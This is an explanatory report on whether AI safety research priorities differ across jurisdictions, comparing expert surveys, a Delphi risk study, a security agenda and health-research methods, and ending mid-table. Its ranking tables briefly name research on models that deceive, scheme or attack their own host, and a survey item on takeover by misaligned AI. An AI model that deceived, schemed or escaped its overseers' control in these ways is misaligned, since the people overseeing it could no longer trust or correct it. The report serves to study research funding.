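# Whether AI safety research priorities differ across jurisdictions, deployment contexts and affected populations

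## What does it mean for research priorities to differ?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, methods for supervising AI agents that act on their own, and many more routine checks, such as whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Yoruba. Nobody can fund all of it at once, so researchers, governments and international panels have begun to publish lists of what should come first, often on behalf of the whole world.

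Suppose a research funder in one country and a science ministry in another rank the same list of research problems differently. The countries may differ in what they need, what they want or what they can do. Or the countries may be much alike, and the rankings may differ mainly because the funder asked machine-learning professors and the ministry asked civil servants.

### Ranking risks, research and policies

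A research priority is a research direction's place in an order of what to fund or do first. Many published rankings order something else.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ranked 24 kinds of AI risk using a Delphi study, an expert survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. The 272 participants judged how likely and how severe the harm from each risk would be. Saeri and colleagues point out that they did not ask how hard each risk is to reduce, so a funder can't use the ranking directly as a list of what to study. A catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to mitigate might call for limits on deployment, while an easy fix for a moderate risk might be an excellent use of money. Some risks need little research because the solution is already known. For example, a government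 may know how to stop a type of fraud but not pay anyone to enforce the rule.

Research rankings compare lines of work. For example, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 specialists rate areas of technical research.

Governments weigh AI safety against other policy goals. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. All fourteen strategies strongly emphasised economic development, but their attention to safety ranged from low to high. A low rating shows that safety got little attention relative to growth and public services, but it doesn't show how that government would rank safety problems against each other. Ratings also depend on the type of document, as Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium-high for safety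 and its speeches were rated low.

Iluobe and Selvan also ask whether low attention to safety is just sensible prioritisation by governments short of money for health, schools and infrastructure. They grant the argument some merit but think it incomplete. They argue that safety cannot be left until later, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses to AI are already present in African countries, and that large technology firms help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. If firms do have this influence, a government's policy ranking partly reflects it and is weak evidence of what research the country needs.

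### Importance and tractability

People usually rank research problems by judging their importance and tractability. Importance is how much harm solving a problem would avert, and tractability is how much progress a given amount of money and time would produce.

O'Brien and colleagues measured importance and tractability by asking experts to rate a statement about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement said that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement said that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They then multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score of up to 25. Multiplying lowers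 the result for areas with uneven scores, so an area with scores of 5 and 1 gets 5, while an area with two 3s gets 9.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any such definition shapes the result. Two years is a short time, so slow research does badly. The threshold for severe harm also affects comparisons between countries. If, hypothetically, ten million people each lost $200 to AI-assisted scams, the direct loss would be $2 billion, well below the threshold, even if $200 was a month's income for most of them.

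Ranking research by importance can give a very different order from ranking it by cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents an agenda that the company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, with a top ten for each. The most cost-effective items are shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to need large partnerships with governments or deep technical research, and many of them are also among the hardest to carry out. The same experts can therefore recommend two different orders for the same field, without any disagreement between countries.

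### Four reasons why two rankings may differ

The facts may differ. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) breaks risk down as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign only means that the parts interact. The hazard is the source of harm, including how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how far people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them when they do. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by going slower (hazard), choosing safer roads (exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (vulnerability).

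Exposure alone can determine whether a hazard causes harm. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a United Nations explainer, compares two typhoons of the highest category that struck the north-west Pacific in 2013. Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres an hour, had no impact on people or property. Haiyan affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Its winds were stronger, at 315 kilometres an hour, but the outcomes differed mostly because of what lay in each storm's path.

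The same reasoning applies to AI. Criminals in two countries may have the same voice-cloning tool, but in one country people handle most of their finances by phone, and in the other banks refund victims. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the attributes that can make people vulnerable to AI. The help available afterwards also matters, and *Disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, includes the capacity to cope as a fourth part of risk. Fraud research can therefore be more important in one place than in another even when the technology is identical. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) similarly says that African countries share some AI risks with everyone, while other risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries.

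Readers may need to check how each study uses terms such as vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues define it as exposure and sensitivity together, so a high rating in their study could come from either. The difference matters to funders because each calls for different research. If the problem is exposure, researchers might look for ways to keep the hazard from reaching people so often. If it is sensitivity, they might look for ways to reduce the harm each encounter does.

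Values may also differ where the facts are the same. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's disagreements about vulnerability as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle them. They describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle them. UNDRR likewise notes that which risks people consider tolerable depends on social, political and cultural conditions.

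Health research has a longer record of measuring such differences. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, experts score research ideas on criteria such as expected reduction in disease, ease of delivery and effect on equity, and a wider group may then weight the criteria. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) describes three groups that weighted the criteria in 2006. Members of an international network on research priorities gave most weight to reducing disease, people at a child health conference in Washington favoured ease of delivery, and a South African group favoured equity.

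People rank five criteria from 1 to 5, and each criterion's weight is the average rank, 3, divided by the mean rank it receives. A mean rank of 2.47 gives 3 ÷ 2.47 = 1.21, or 21% more weight than under equal treatment. Equity gained 30% in a South African exercise on child health and lost 17% in an Indian exercise on diseases that pass from animals to humans. Yet the weights did not change the top 20 research options in the South African exercise or the top 15 in the Indian one. People with different values can still want the same research, at least when the leading options do well on most criteria.

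Values have more influence when ideas that score too low on them are excluded. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a minimum score of 80% for equity. An idea that scored 90% on equity and 50–70% on everything else would pass, while one that scored 60% on equity and 80–90% on everything else would be excluded. In practice, the exercises rarely used such thresholds, and those that did typically set them at 25–30%, too low to exclude many ideas.

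A country may also lack the capacity to do the research, which is different from UNDRR's capacity to cope with a disaster. Scoring forms can include research capacity without anyone remarking on it. On the form in *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, experts judge whether a study could answer a research question, based partly on existing research capacity. A shortage of researchers can therefore lower a question's score even when the number of newborn deaths is unchanged.

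The remaining reason is that different kinds of people answered. According to Yoshida and colleagues, people from funding institutions tend to favour reducing disease, programme managers favour deliverability, and members of the public often favour equity and ethics. If a study surveys funders in one country and the public in another, a difference between occupations will look like a difference between nations. The three-group comparison from 2006 has this weakness, since the groups differed in profession as well as place and each received a different version of the questionnaire.

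Priority rankings can also differ within a single panel. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th when all participants picked their top three concerns, but 20th by severity, which participants rated only for risks in their own field. Both the question and the people answering it changed between the two rankings, and Saeri and colleagues can't say how much each contributed to the difference.

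Priorities really do differ between places when the difference comes from facts, values or capacity. A difference that comes from the sample should vanish once the same kinds of people answer the same questions in both places. Treating a whole region as one respondent is equally risky. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners and concluded that “Global South”, which often covers more than 70 countries, tends to obscure the differences among them. They add that technology companies fund AI ethics research in these countries in ways that can put the companies' products ahead of local needs. Local researchers' current work is therefore an unreliable guide to their own priorities.

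### What a single agenda would have in common

People who call for one global agenda, or object to one, may have any of four things in mind.

The least demanding form of agreement on research priorities is a common list of problems worth studying, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew participants from 11 countries. Two countries can accept the same list and disagree completely about which problems to study first.

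A common ranking makes sense only if everyone is ranking for the same purpose. In the CHNRI method, organisers first define the context. Another article in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* explains that this includes the health issue, the population that should benefit, the timeframe, the appetite for risk and the expected returns. If two AI funders have different populations in mind, or if one expects results in two years and the other in twenty, they are answering different questions even if they are ranking the same list.

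Countries that rank research priorities in the same order may still divide their money differently. If the top priority needs $50 million and a ministry has $3 million, the ministry may do more good by paying for all of the third priority than for a small part of the first. Countries might also split the work so that each does what it is best placed to do.

Whether countries can share methods and tests is a separate question from whether they share priorities. Two countries may both rank deepfake fraud first (a deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice) and still need different recordings to test a detector, because their people speak different languages over different telephone networks. A country with no interest in a global ranking of priorities may still be willing to use a test that someone else has built.

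People in a region can accept one part of a research agenda, such as its list of problems, and reject another, such as how those problems are ranked. "Africa needs its own agenda" could mean that the list is missing a problem, that the ranking is wrong, that the funding goes elsewhere, or that the tests don't work in Africa. Each complaint has a different remedy.

### A worked example: "not here" and "not needed"

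The following numbers are invented. Two countries score three research directions from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and multiply.

| Research direction | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological misuse of AI | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Safety in local languages | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Detection of deepfake fraud | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Country A ranks tests for biological misuse first and Country B ranks them last, although both gave them the highest possible score for importance. Country B ranks them last because $10 million over two years would buy very little there. It has no suitable laboratories, and no AI company lets the country's researchers test the strongest models.

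Now suppose that Country B had the laboratories and the access, but judged that the tests would avert almost no harm to its people. It might score them 1 × 5, which is also 5, and they would again come last, this time because they aren't needed. Anyone who sees only the product can't tell the two cases apart, though they call for opposite responses. In the second case, Country B should spend its money on something else. In the first, it could negotiate access to models, send researchers to Country A or share the cost of a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to the most advanced models to enable safety research. If access raised Country B's tractability score from 1 to 3, the tests would score 15 and move up to second. With a tractability score of 4, they would come first, as they do in Country A.

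Averaging across countries makes the error larger. With one Country A and nine countries like Country B in its original position, without laboratories or access, the mean score for the biological tests is (20 + 9 × 5) ÷ 10 = 6.5, compared with 16 for languages and 12 for fraud. A "global" ranking based on these means would put the biological tests last, even though all ten countries consider the problem they address the most important.

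Even the 1 in Country B's column assumes that the ministry must spend its money at home. The tractability statement that O'Brien and colleagues used doesn't specify where the $10 million must be spent. If Country B's ministry may fund work in Country A's laboratories, the 1 becomes a 4 without anyone building anything new.

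## Which research directions do experts rank highest?

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate the importance and tractability of technical AI safety topics, in a survey published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe it as the first study to quantify expert opinion across a comprehensive list of these topics. The experts ranked testing and monitoring highest, such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon or monitoring AI agents. But so few people rated each topic that changing one answer can reorder the top topics, and the survey did not record which countries the raters came from.

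### Who answered and what they rated

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical safety research into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. They based the list mainly on a 2024 review of language-model safety by Anwar and colleagues and revised it with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers chosen as examples of each sub-area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and could skip any sub-area within them. They made 546 assessments, about five per sub-area.

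Respondents rated each sub-area on the importance and tractability statements described earlier. Severe harm meant "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact", and the extra investment was $10 million over two years. The promise score is importance multiplied by tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. These are the top ten of the remaining 76:

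| Place | Research sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models can deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
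| 4 | Tools for monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
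| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

The mathematical theory of why neural networks learn ranked last. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher on both questions, so hardly anyone thought the whole field was a bad investment.

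### How one answer reorders the top places

The importance score is an average of n answers, so if one person lowers their importance answer by one point, the promise score falls by the tractability score divided by n.

Three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the average would be 4.67 and the promise score would be 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, putting forecasting third. If that person had given it a 3, the score would be 18.42, putting it sixth.

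The second-place ranking of weapons tests is just as unsteady. Their average importance rating of 4.67 must come from two 5s and a 4. If the 4 had been a 5, weapons tests would score 21.67 and come first. If one person had instead rated tractability a point lower, they would score 18.67 and come fifth. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, so a one-point drop in one importance rating lowers its score by only 4.25 ÷ 16 = 0.27 and moves it down one place.

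Averages of very few answers also tend to land at the extremes. Eight of the 76 sub-areas had only three importance ratings, and they ranked 1, 2, 12, 68, 70, 74, 75 and 76. Some of these extreme rankings may reflect real differences, since four of the low-ranked sub-areas are in the same category, deep learning theory, and experts may have good reasons to think it does little to prevent disasters. But it would be odd if the topics with the fewest ratings also happened to be the best and the worst.

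More answers would help with all of this, but they wouldn't change the fact that different people rated different topics. A 4 from the security specialists may not mean the same as a 4 from the theorists. If one group is half a point more generous than another on both questions, a sub-area that would have scored 4 × 4 = 16 scores 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 instead, which moves it from 19th place to second. People may also favour their own research, and O'Brien and colleagues say they couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous.

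The result for detecting hidden abilities is among the more reliable, because that sub-area had the most raters and the closest agreement. Evaluation methods, ranked 14th, also had at least 14 raters on each question and little disagreement. The case for better testing is therefore much stronger than the case for putting any particular kind of test first. "Verifiable and robust AI architectures", meaning systems built so that engineers can prove things about their behaviour, ranked 45th, but its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other sub-area. A funder who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that experts are indifferent to it.

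O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. They say that every sub-area on their short list of the 15 most promising averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in interactions between agents (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50) scored below 4 on tractability. Exactly 15 sub-areas in the full results meet the threshold, but two of them are missing from the short list, which seems to be the 15 with the highest promise scores.

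One sub-area missing from the list is pluralistic value alignment, which is research on AI systems that can accommodate several value systems and adapt to different cultural contexts. It scored 4.00 on both questions. Only four people rated it, so the score is weak evidence, but the evidence for several entries on the list is no stronger.

### What the survey could not rank

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, which looks at how AI systems interact with people and institutions. Their list has nothing, for example, on how a hospital should supervise a diagnostic tool or which complaints procedures work for people wrongly refused by an automated benefits system.

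Many more sub-areas then dropped out because they had too few raters, including all six on fairness, all five on privacy, all five on ethics and all four on accountability. Among them were fairness across languages and cultures, cultural sensitivity, and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, which are some of the topics on which one would most expect countries to differ. These sub-areas have no scores, so their absence doesn't show that experts consider them low priorities.

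The organisers tried to prevent this by spreading their invitations fairly evenly across the categories and, in February 2025, writing to another 45 experts in those with low representation. They suggest that the large share of machine-learning academics may have skewed answers towards topics popular in that field and left views on privacy and fairness underrepresented. The framing may also have put some people off. The opening page introduced the survey as being about harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion, and a researcher who studies unfair loan decisions could reasonably have concluded that it was not meant for them.

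Nobody can reanalyse the data by country, because the optional questions at the end covered field, job, years of experience and type of employer, but not nationality or place of work. Of the 43 people who answered them, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% gave public policy. O'Brien and colleagues call their experts "diverse" in the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, but they have no data on geographical diversity. They name the US Congress and the National Science Foundation, an American funding agency, as bodies that should act on the findings.

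### A harm threshold in dollars

O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm using fixed numbers so that experts from different backgrounds would have something concrete in mind. They compare this to nuclear regulation, where safety goals include numerical targets for the risk of death. A fixed number treats people equally when it measures deaths, since 100 deaths count the same in Malawi as in Germany, but not when it measures money.

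A country of one million people who each produce $5,000 a year has a total annual output of $5 billion. Many Pacific island states have economies this small. If AI-assisted fraud cost such a country a full year's output, the loss would still be only half of the $10 billion threshold. Reaching the threshold would take a loss of $10,000 per person there, compared with about $33 per person in a country of 300 million.

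One could fairly object that a loss on this scale would surely kill more than 100 people in a poor country, as hospitals ran out of medicines and families ran out of food, so an expert who thought of this would count it as severe anyway. But the objection applies to national collapse, not to smaller losses that ruin many households without causing deaths that anyone could trace to AI.

Another objection is that harms add up across borders. The $10 billion in the statement isn't explicitly limited to one event or one country, so an expert could add together the losses from the same scam in fifty countries. This helps small countries only when larger countries, or many other small ones, share their problem. If a safety filter fails in a language that only one small country speaks, there are no losses from other countries to add.

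If severe harm were defined as a loss of at least 1% of national output, the threshold would be $50 million in the imaginary country and $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy, where a $50 billion disaster would no longer count. An absolute threshold suits a funder who wants to prevent the largest total loss, while a relative one suits a funder who cares most about how badly each country suffers. Choosing between them is a value judgement, which the survey's organisers made before anyone answered.

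Nobody answered the same questions with a different threshold, so the effect of this choice on the ranking is unknown. It probably made little difference to weapons tests, which concern mass deaths. It would matter more for research on fraud, discrimination or failures in languages with few speakers. Much of that research had already dropped out for lack of raters.

### A security agenda with two top tens

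*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the agenda that Irregular, RAND and others produced. It covers the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, a narrower field than the O'Brien survey covers, but it includes policy as well as technical work.

The researchers sent 30 interview invitations and conducted five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for groups already working on it. The final list had 68 projects.

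Gekker and colleagues didn't average the importance ratings as they stood. They first converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen beside each number. They then calculated

Cost-effectiveness = Importance ÷ (Effort × (Existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, the formula assumes that a fourth would contribute a quarter of the total.

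| Place | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host |
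| 6 | Public–private partnerships | Sharing information and incidents |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard vocabulary |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Background checks for sensitive staff |

These lists don't follow the scores exactly, because Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on sharing information and adjusted the lists afterwards. By score alone, assessment and auditing protocols would rank second for cost-effectiveness.

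The conversion makes a single 5 worth as much as ten 4s, so one person can have even more influence here than in the O'Brien survey. The deterrence strategy came first with an importance score of 46.89. A group of 14 or fewer can produce that score only with nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2.

(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0) ÷ 9 = 46.89

If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, its score would be 36.89, and it would drop from first to seventh among the projects as originally scored. Its plain average on the 1-to-5 scale is 4.00. The published figures for permission frameworks, in third place, are consistent with five 5s, five 4s and two 3s, which would average 4.25. Deterrence ranked higher because of how the ratings were converted to scores. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings.

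Such a scale has some merit, since the most important project in a field may well be worth ten good ones. But it gives stable results only with a large panel, and this panel was small.

Importance has surprisingly little influence on the cost-effectiveness ranking. The resource hub ranks first, with a score of 2.29, although its importance score of 8.75 is the lowest of all the leading projects. Cost-effectiveness is importance divided by a measure of effort and crowding, which comes to about 4 for the hub (8.75 / 2.29). Confidential computing, which protects a model and its data while they are in use, scores 42.73 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, so its divisor must be around 2,000. Its importance score is about five times the hub's, but its divisor is several hundred times larger.

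Counting existing efforts can also undervalue work for a country outside the main research centres. If ten groups already publish incident playbooks, all written for American companies, the formula would divide the value of a Kenyan playbook by eleven. This greatly undervalues the playbook if hospitals in Nairobi can't use any of the ten.

Gekker and colleagues call their participants global experts, but they name countries for only two of them, interviewees from the US and UK governments. For workshop participants, they report only sector and expertise. The priorities seem to have been written with the United States in mind. The top project was originally about "USG [US government] clarifying strategic posture". Sharing intelligence with AI labs and vetting their staff are likewise priorities for a country with labs that foreign spies want to steal from. Most countries have no such labs,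 so their governments could agree with every score and still find few projects on the list to fund.

Commercial interests may also have influenced the agenda. Irregular sells red-teaming and security assessments, and the agenda recommends developing red-teaming specifications and assessment protocols. Gekker and colleagues disclose this in detail, and RAND had independent reviewers check the method and recommendations for bias.

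### Where the two studies overlap

Both studies scored some of the same kinds of work, although the projects don't match exactly.

| Topic | 2025 survey: importance, tractability (place of 76) | 2026 agenda: importance, cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4.57, 3.43 (23rd) | 42.73, 0.02 |
| Protecting model weights | 4.50, 3.25 (31st) | 35.54, 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 3.82, 3.09 (54th) | 35.20, 0.03 |
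| Controls on AI agents | 4.67, 4.22 (4th) | 46.00, 0.03 |

The two panels agree most closely on protecting models from theft, which both considered very important and hard to do cheaply. In the O'Brien survey, controlling access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) ranked 44th by promise score because its tractability score was only 2.75. On importance alone, it would be joint third. A government that can spend $500 million over ten years should probably rank research directions by importance rather than by promise score.

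The two panels' apparent disagreement is over agents, but they could hold the same opinions about agents and still produce these results. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents thought $10 million would achieve a lot in monitoring agents, while permission frameworks scored poorly on cost-effectiveness in the agenda. Monitoring what an agent does is a different project from deciding what it may do. The agenda's formula also penalises crowded topics, whereas the survey's tractability question didn't ask about crowding.

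The agreement is encouraging, but the studies may not be fully independent. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, is an author of the 2026 agenda and also gave feedback on the 2025 survey. There are also no records of where the participants live, so the two panels may just be samples of the same community.

### Rankings that include policy

Technical research can rank much lower when a survey also includes policy work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about risks of human extinction or permanent loss of control. In February 2026, respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations led the list. Technical AI safety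 research came 10th, chosen by 15% of respondents.

This is consistent with the O'Brien survey. People can think technical research is essential and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere, because technical research already gets more money. But it does suggest that leaving out governance affected the survey's results. Definitions can also exclude technical topics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of some 800 links to research, concentrates on unintended effects of future systems. It leaves out misuse and general tests of ability, so it would exclude much of the work on weapons and hacking that ranked highly in the O'Brien survey. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks in their Delphi study, and they have proposed a separate Delphi study to rate ways of reducing those risks on effectiveness and tractability.

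One commenter on the summit survey argued that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and had given them memos promoting some of the views that the survey then found. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the effect was real.

Even within this group, opinions differed with expectations about how soon AI will advance. On average, respondents leaned slightly against putting more resources into the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI (a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). But those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards fewer.

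## Can expert panels detect differences between regions?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't record where their experts came from. Saeri and colleagues reported the region of 211 panellists in their Delphi study, of whom two were African. A panel like this can show what North American and European experts think, but not whether African or Latin American experts would disagree. A 2024 United Nations survey reached far more people outside the West. Respondents from different regions ranked AI harms in much the same order, and some of the widest gaps were between Africa and Asia rather than between the West and other regions.

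### How the panel rated severity

Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk. Panellists rated severity only in their own fields, so 163 rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

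For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The scale described ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democracy. These are the levels for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
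| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An expert who put 20 points on catastrophic, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial, 15 on minor and 5 on negligible would give the risk an average severity of 3.45.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

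| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 apart on a five-point scale, so the order within this group means very little. The average also gives catastrophes little extra weight, because a 5 counts only a quarter more than a 4 even though it could mean a hundred times as many deaths. Gekker and colleagues instead counted a 5 as ten times a 4.

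Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Among the leading risks, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) fell the most, from about 17% to 7%.

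The experts who gave these high figures seem to have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. Some treated losses above $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which makes sense if the $100 billion threshold covers total losses over five years. On that reading, ordinary online fraud may already qualify. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also qualify, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others wrote about engineered viruses. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. They add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do.

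The mitigation scenario is even less specific. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept its description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies. A panellist in Brussels might picture regulators enforcing a detailed law, while one in a country without an AI regulator might picture a voluntary code. Their answers could then differ because of the policies they imagined rather than the risk.

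### Top concerns, sectors and actors

The panel's top concerns were widely spread. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, less than half the share of the most common choice.

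Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. They rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecoms, scored highest for harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy. National security scored highest for weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. Finance scored highly for fraud and security flaws. Health care got a median of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hospitality, the arts, and a combined sector of agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing mostly got 2 or 3.

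Seven kinds of actor received separate ratings for vulnerability and for responsibility:

| Actor | Vulnerability (typical median) | Responsibility (typical median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| Affected people who may not use AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| General-purpose AI developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Specialised AI developers | 3–4 | Not summarised |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4–5 |
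| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |
| Organisations that deploy AI | Not summarised | Moderate to high |

("Not summarised" means that Saeri and colleagues describe no overall pattern in their text, though they plot the individual medians.)

The panel agreed most at the extremes of the scale. Of the combinations of actor and risk with a median vulnerability of 5, 81% met the test for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it (a supplement gives the second threshold as 50%). A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half the raters answered 5, so these combinations were close to meeting the second requirement, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require a majority to answer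 3.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's online summary, interprets the sector ratings as evidence that many sectors face overlapping risks, rather than each facing a unique set. This favours shared research, at least across industries. The ratings provide little evidence about regional differences, because nobody rated the same sector in two countries. The scale also groups a farmer in Malawi and a lawyer in Berlin together as "affected stakeholders".

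The sector definitions come from a North American classification that groups charities, civic groups and religious organisations with hotels and restaurants. Experts agreed almost unanimously that this sector was not very vulnerable. One panellist objected that it includes organisations holding data on the world's most vulnerable people, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the records of more than 515,000 of them. In a country where aid agencies run clinics and distribute food, a low rating for "accommodation, food and other services" could badly mislead a research funder.

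Some panellists wrote about regional differences. One expected AI that works worse for some groups to do disproportionately severe harm in communities that speak low-resource languages and in countries with little digital infrastructure. Another called the Global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the Global North. But panellists were asked to rate each risk's severity once for the whole world, so two perfectly informed experts, one in Nairobi and one in Toronto, should give the same rating even if the risk were ten times worse in Nairobi.

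### What two African panellists can show

The table below lists the panel's regions and the probability that each region's group would include no one who holds a given view, if its members were a random sample of that region's experts.

| Region | Panellists | Chance of missing a view held by 30% | Chance of missing a view held by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
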